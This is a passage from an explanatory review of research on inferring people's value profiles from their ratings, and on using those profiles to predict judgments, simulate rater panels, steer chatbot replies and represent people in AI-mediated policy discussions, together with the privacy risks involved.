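Sorensen and colleagues also give a moral argument for describing people by their values. It draws on luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Nobody chooses the country or economic opportunities they are born into. Upbringing shapes values too, but people can reflect on their values and adopt or reject them. On this view, representing someone by values they endorse is easier to justify than representing them by a group they did not choose to join.

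The argument depends on people endorsing the values in their profiles. Dana hasn't endorsed an encoder's guess from seven ratings, and that guess may be as wrong about her as a stereotype would be. The argument therefore supports profiles that people have written or approved themselves much more than it supports inferred ones. It is also weaker against demographics that people can change, such as religion or party, and on OpinionQA these were the ones that predicted answers well.

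Even if values describe a person better than demographics do, demographics are still needed to check for fairness, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If a content filter built on profiles predicted women's judgments less accurately than men's, a developer could discover this only by knowing which raters are women. Researchers could find that the DICES clusters cut across gender and race only because the dataset records both.

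### Small effects that add up

A low score for demographics on individual predictions doesn't make them useless for predicting what a whole population thinks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each judgment of whether a text is offensive into three parts:

*y* = *c*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*, *z*) + *ε*

Here *c*(*x*) is how people in general see the text *x*, *δ*(*x*, *z*) is the shift typical of people with demographics *z*, and *ε* is what is peculiar to the individual. Demographics can't predict *ε*, which is usually large. But when a model predicts the average rating of *n* people, their individual differences partly cancel out. The contribution of these differences to the squared error shrinks to *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of *ε*, while the demographic shifts don't shrink.

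Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets, including DICES, with nine prompted language models and four trained ones. The models first estimated the general view of a text, then whether the annotator would disagree with it, and then gave a verdict. In the most elaborate version, they also reasoned in words about how someone with the annotator's background might read the text. For individuals, this version did no better than a model given no information about the annotator. Balanced accuracy went from 0.587 to 0.588 for prompted models and fell from 0.583 to 0.565 for trained ones. For populations, the mean squared error fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128 for prompted models and from 0.120 to 0.075 for trained ones.

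Part of the gain in the population result may come simply from variety in the descriptions. A model given no information about the annotators tends to give the same yes or no for all of them, so its average lies close to 0 or 1. Varied descriptions spread the answers out, which could improve the average even if the descriptions were partly wrong. Shuffling the demographics among annotators would show how much of the gain depends on pairing each annotator with the correct demographics.

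Their measurements otherwise agree well with the value-profile results. No single demographic field explained more than 1.7% of the disagreement within items on DICES, or more than 6.2% on any of the three datasets. By a rough conversion, 1.7% is a little under 0.01 nats, so even a decoder that used the best field perfectly would gain far less than the 0.074 nats from a profile. Overall agreement between annotators was between 63% and 71%, and two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

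Demographics are therefore a poor guide to what Dana will say, but they could still help when a developer wants a model to match the spread of opinion in a population. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without demographics, so their results don't show whether demographics would still help once the model has everyone's profile.

### Which raters the models predict well

All of these figures are averages, which can hide poor predictions for some people. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) checked for this across 46 English datasets and 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings from past ratings, without using demographics. For each annotator, they compared how often other people rated the same text differently with the error in predicting that annotator's ratings. Their regression controlled for differences in dataset difficulty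 and algorithm performance.

The algorithms predicted raters who agree with others significantly better than raters who don't. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because careless raters disagree with everyone and no method can predict them. But other raters disagree because they have unusual, consistent views. Majority vote overrules these raters, which is the main reason to model individuals at all, and an algorithm that serves them worst has the same problem to a lesser degree.

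Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people within a dataset and found that predictions were not significantly worse for those who had rated fewer texts. In the value-profile experiments, Sorensen and colleagues gave the decoder more or fewer past ratings by the same people, and each additional batch generally improved predictions. The two studies measure different things, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

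There is reason to expect the same weakness in profile clusters, although Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test value profiles. The clustering algorithm minimizes the total loss over all raters, so an outlook that few people hold has little influence on which profiles it chooses. The outlook may also be missing from the candidate profiles. If one rater in a hundred holds it, a random draw of 100 profiles has a 37% chance of including none from these raters. The algorithm would then assign them the closest profile available, even if it fits them poorly.

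Sorensen and colleagues propose measuring a rater's loss under the best available profile, which could reveal such cases. A high loss means either that no profile describes the rater or that the rater is careless. Asking raters to judge a few items twice would help distinguish the two, since careless raters are more likely to change their answers.

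## Reading, editing and steering with a profile

A value profile predicts ratings less well than the past answers it summarizes, so the main reason to use one is that people can read it. They can check the profile and change it, and the predictions should then change as they would expect. Sorensen and colleagues call this steering. In their experiments, steering means only that the decoder predicts a different rating for the same item when given a different profile. They did not steer a chatbot's replies, although others have since tried.

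### Whether predictions follow the wording

To check that predictions follow a profile's meaning, Sorensen and colleagues ran each item through the decoder with 100 profiles and picked profiles whose predicted distributions differed most. They showed a Gemini model the item, two profiles and two distributions, and asked it to match each profile to its distribution.

One ValuePrism item asks whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. With a profile that describes a strong belief in individual liberty, the decoder gave "moral" 92%. With a profile that puts the collective good above individual needs, it gave "immoral" 94%. Most readers would correctly match these results to the profiles.

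Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini was right in 96.3% of cases on Hatespeech-Kumar, 95.5% on DICES, 94.8% on OpinionQA, 91.7% on ValuePrism, 89.8% on Habermas-Likert and 80.0% on PRISM. PRISM probably came last because its decoder had learned little about individual raters.

This is good evidence that the decoder responds to what profiles mean, but the test was easy. The experimenters chose for maximum contrast from the 4,950 possible pairs of a hundred profiles. Editing one line of a profile will usually change the prediction much less, and the test can't show whether those small changes also make sense. The judge was a language model from the same family as the encoder that wrote the profiles, and people may read the phrases differently. On DICES, a decoder that had learned only how tolerant each profile sounds might well have passed.

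Profiles can also contradict themselves. One DICES profile includes both "Sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional" and "Prioritizes intention over impact", which conflict when someone gives offence by accident. Sorensen and colleagues leave open how decoders handle such conflicts.

### Separating values from noise

The value-profile decoders are well calibrated, so when they give an answer a 70% probability, raters choose it about 70% of the time. Calibration matters because two people with the same values may still rate an item differently, so the right prediction for a profile is often a spread of probabilities across answers.

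With calibrated predictions, a developer can split the disagreement on an item *x* into two parts:

H(*Y* | *x*) = I(*V* → *Y* | *x*) + H(*Y* | *x*, *V*)

The left side is the uncertainty about a rating before the decoder sees any profile. The first term on the right is the part that profiles remove, and the second is what remains.

Suppose raters split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic" on each of two conversations, so the uncertainty is 0.69 nats for both. For the first conversation, the decoder gives "toxic" 95% with half of the profiles and 5% with the other half. The remaining uncertainty is 0.20 nats, so differences in values account for 0.49 nats. For the second, it gives "toxic" 50% with every profile, so differences in values account for none of the uncertainty. Clearer instructions to raters might settle the second disagreement but probably not the first. An overconfident decoder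 would make random variation look like differences in values.

Past answers contain usable information that profiles miss (0.041 nats on OpinionQA), so Sorensen and colleagues go too far in calling the remainder irreducible. Good calibration doesn't show that a profile is accurate, because decoders given other rater representations were similarly well calibrated.

A decoder's calibration depends on its training. In a side experiment, Sorensen and colleagues tried three decoders not trained on the dataset being tested: the pretrained Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version (the kind chatbots use), and a "soup" made by averaging the weights of the decoders trained on the other five datasets. All three were less accurate and less well calibrated than the decoder trained for the task. The instruction-tuned model was more accurate than the pretrained one on five of six datasets but had higher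 loss on four, because it was overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated. The soup's loss was equal to or lower than the pretrained model's on every dataset, so some skill at reading profiles carries over to new tasks.

An ordinary chatbot may therefore give unreliable probabilities when a developer pastes a profile into its prompt. In his dissertation, Sorensen reports a broader problem, that current instruction-tuning methods made models harder to steer to subjective judgments.

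### A simulated panel of raters

A trained decoder and a set of profiles can stand in for a panel of raters. Sorensen and colleagues used such a panel to predict how much real raters would agree on an item. For each item, they drew 100 profiles that the encoder had written without seeing that item, and calculated the chance that two panel members would give the same answer. They could do this on only three datasets (Hatespeech-Kumar, ValuePrism and Habermas-Likert) because in the others, raters either had no items in common or all rated the same ones.

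Predicted and observed agreement correlated positively on all three, and significantly on the first two. But the predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation between items (R² below 0.2), partly because a typical item had only about five real raters. When five people choose between two answers, the share of pairs who agree can only be 40%, 60% or 100%. Even a perfect forecast of the underlying rate would fit such coarse figures poorly.

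The experiment is also weak evidence about whether the profiles themselves are useful. If *p*(*y* | *x*, *v*) is the decoder's probability for answer *y* with profile *v*, two panel members *v* and *w* agree with probability Σ*ᵧ* *p*(*y* | *x*, *v*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*). Averaged over all pairs in a large panel, this is almost exactly Σ*ᵧ* *p̄*(*y* | *x*)², where *p̄* is the panel's average prediction, so it doesn't matter which rater holds which view. A decoder with no information about raters estimates the same average directly, and might have done as well. A harder test would be to use the panel to predict which raters will disagree with each other, which does depend on the profiles.

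### Explanations in a person's own words

In the results so far, the decoder predicts a choice from a short list. Sorensen and colleagues also tested their decoder on the written explanations in Habermas-Likert. Past examples helped it predict these, but neither profiles nor demographics helped significantly, perhaps because of writing style or the small dataset.

Work from 2026 extends further into written text and to whole conversations, but it describes people in different ways: a summary of their labelling and writing habits, survey answers turned into sentences, scores on a values questionnaire, or an interview. Results for one kind of description don't necessarily apply to the others, or to profiles inferred from ratings.

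Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, had models imitate both the labels and the written explanations of particular annotators. They used two datasets with four annotators each, one on inference between sentences and one on paraphrases. One baseline was a profile that a model wrote from 50 of the annotator's examples, covering labelling tendencies and explanation style. To score the explanations, a judge model saw each generated answer next to the four humans' answers and picked the one it most resembled, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, a small open model:

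| What the model had to go on | Inference: label correct | Inference: annotator identified | Paraphrases: score correct | Paraphrases: annotator identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ID only | 47.2% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Profile | 49.2% | 24.0% | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 46.3% |
| Profile and examples | 54.5% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Training on the annotator's data | 63.8% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
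| The same, plus contrasts with other annotators | 62.7% | 32.8% | 45.5% | 56.0% |

A profile alone barely helped on the inference task. On paraphrases, it made the explanations more recognizable but didn't make the scores more accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that compact summaries miss fine-grained behavior. But this was a harsh test of profiles because nobody had trained the model to use them, whereas the value-profile decoders were trained on thousands of ratings with profiles attached.

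Their analysis also supports the view that past examples helped on Habermas-Likert by revealing personal habits. A classifier identified the author of a single label and explanation about 57% of the time, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50. People evidently have stable habits that show only over many examples. These habits go beyond surface style, since the human annotators were still almost perfectly identifiable after the experimenters removed everything predictable from simple features such as length and wording.

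### Personas from survey answers

Profiles do better when the goal is to predict a population. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey responses from ten countries, including Sweden and Ghana. They turned each respondent's answers to a core set of questions, about topics such as religion, authority and family, into short descriptive sentences. A language model then answered other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged its answers by country.

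Across twelve models, these value personas usually predicted national averages better than demographic descriptions or a country's name did. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference.

The sentences also worked better than the same survey answers given as raw examples, the reverse of what the value-profile experiments found. One likely reason is that each survey answer became its own sentence, so no details were lost in summarizing. Another is that the models had no training on the task, and a plain description may be easier for them to use than a list of questions and answers.

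The simulated populations were much less varied than real ones. The usual fix is to raise the "temperature" *T*, which flattens a model's probabilities, but this also tends to drag the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correcting factor:

*qₖ* ∝ *pₖ*^(1/*T*) · exp(*β* *rₖ*)

Here *pₖ* is the model's original probability for answer *k*, *rₖ* is that answer's position on the scale, and *β* is the number that keeps the average unchanged. With *T* fitted on the other questions, the spread of answers came much closer to the human spread, but this does not show that any single persona answers as its respondent would.

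### Steering what a chatbot writes

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) steered a chatbot's replies with value profiles in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. Their profiles are lists of numbers rather than plain-language descriptions. The numbers come from a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person cares about each of the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security or caring for others. The profiles came from 959 people in the United States, of whom the researchers selected 152 with very different priorities.

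For each request, a classifier gives every value a relevance *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies *r* by the user's score *u*, which is negative for values they rank below their own average, and steers towards the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far away from an ailing father. Caring is fully relevant and the user scores 1.1 on it, so its product is 1.1. Independence is half relevant and the user scores 0.8, so its product is 0.4. Achievement is fully relevant, but the user scores −0.4, so its product is −0.4. The reply should stress caring and independence and play down achievement.

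Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas and tested the system, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, on some that they had kept out of training. A second model rated which values each reply expressed, and they correlated the resulting ranking with the user's own (1 is the same order and 0 is no relation). The correlation was 0.13 for the ordinary model, and adding the user's demographics did not improve it. It rose to 0.29 with all 19 priorities in the prompt, 0.37 with only the selected values, and 0.52 when they also fine-tuned the model towards those values. The gain from selecting values suggests that a long profile may work better if the system first picks out the lines relevant to the request.

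Human readers noticed less of a difference. On a six-point scale, 51 participants rated the targeted values at 4.44 in ordinary replies and 4.62 in replies to the prompt with selected values. They did not rate the fine-tuned model's replies for values, so there is no human check on the strongest result. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of reasoning, from 4.10 to 3.88 out of 5 according to human readers and by more according to the judge model.

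Steering worked least well for people who prize power, status and achievement, perhaps because chatbots lean towards caution and concern for others by default. A reply that expresses someone's values also isn't necessarily good advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately measured how well a reply matched a person's values, not whether the person liked the reply or benefited from it.

### Agents that speak for someone

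A model could also argue on a person's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three procedures: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them to take their place in the discussion, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy.

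Participants preferred to speak for themselves. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the representative closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire given after each procedure. The effect sizes they report imply that the representative closed 58% of the satisfaction gap on the direct comparison at the end, and 40% on ratings during the discussions.

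People generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but this explained almost none of their preference for speaking in person. Some said they had no agency, and one felt that the agent "was steamrolled". People evidently want more from being represented than an accurate description of their views.

Agents can also represent people unequally. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions called for longer messages, less cooperation or explicit figures. The other participants in the human study's discussions were also AI agents, so the study can't show how representatives would fare in a group of real people. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

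### The case for a profile people can edit

A value profile is written in plain language, so the person it describes could correct it, as Sorensen and colleagues point out. Most systems that model their users store the result in a form nobody can read. Dana, the invented rater, could delete the guess that she finds jokes about public institutions acceptable and write that jokes about the clergy hurt people. The decoder should then assign a higher probability that she would rate the joke about priests as toxic. If the decoder used her raw ratings instead, she would have to find the examples that misled it or rate more conversations.

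Editing may also help people think about their values. Sorensen and colleagues loosely compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their judgments about particular cases or their general principles until the two fit together. Ratings are like the judgments, and the encoder generates draft principles from them. Dana might read in her profile that she cares more about who gets hurt than about tone, agree, and then wonder why she rated a cruel joke as acceptable.

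The person has to take part for this to work. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent took their place. This small but significant difference suggests that delegating gives people slightly less occasion to change their minds.

Sorensen and colleagues did not have raters edit their profiles, so how well editing works is unknown. The profile a person endorses may not be the one that best predicts their ratings. For example, one profile in the DICES experiments includes "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity". Few people would leave that line in, even if it were true and useful to the decoder. Dana's own version of her profile is probably the right one for a content filter that serves her, but it might be worse for predicting how she will rate.

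### Risks and proposed remedies

An employer or advertiser can read a profile as easily as the person it describes. People may not want their values exposed, and their ratings can reveal more than they expect, as the political clusters on OpinionQA show. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matched to someone's values is likely to persuade them more, whatever the sender's motive.

The guesses can also be wrong, because several sets of values may fit the same ratings and the encoder may choose between them arbitrarily. Dana let a crude joke about a politician pass, which might mean that she tolerates crudeness or that she dislikes the politician. The experiments used only English profiles, and Sorensen and colleagues expect worse results for people whose values are hard to express in common language.

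Simulated ratings carry a further risk if developers use them in place of real ones. They cost little to produce, but they can misrepresent the people whose profiles they are based on, and those people have no chance to object.

To protect privacy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people create their own profiles, for example through an interview, so that they choose what to disclose. Shared cluster profiles are another option. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider informed, revocable consent a precondition, and want systems to notify users when a reply has been tailored to their values.

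Sorensen and colleagues propose correcting mistaken profiles by letting users edit them and by having a system choose the next items for a person to rate based on how much they would reveal about that person's values. Having Dana rate a second joke about a different politician might settle the question. They also call for studying whose values profiles represent badly and for asking people directly how well represented they feel.
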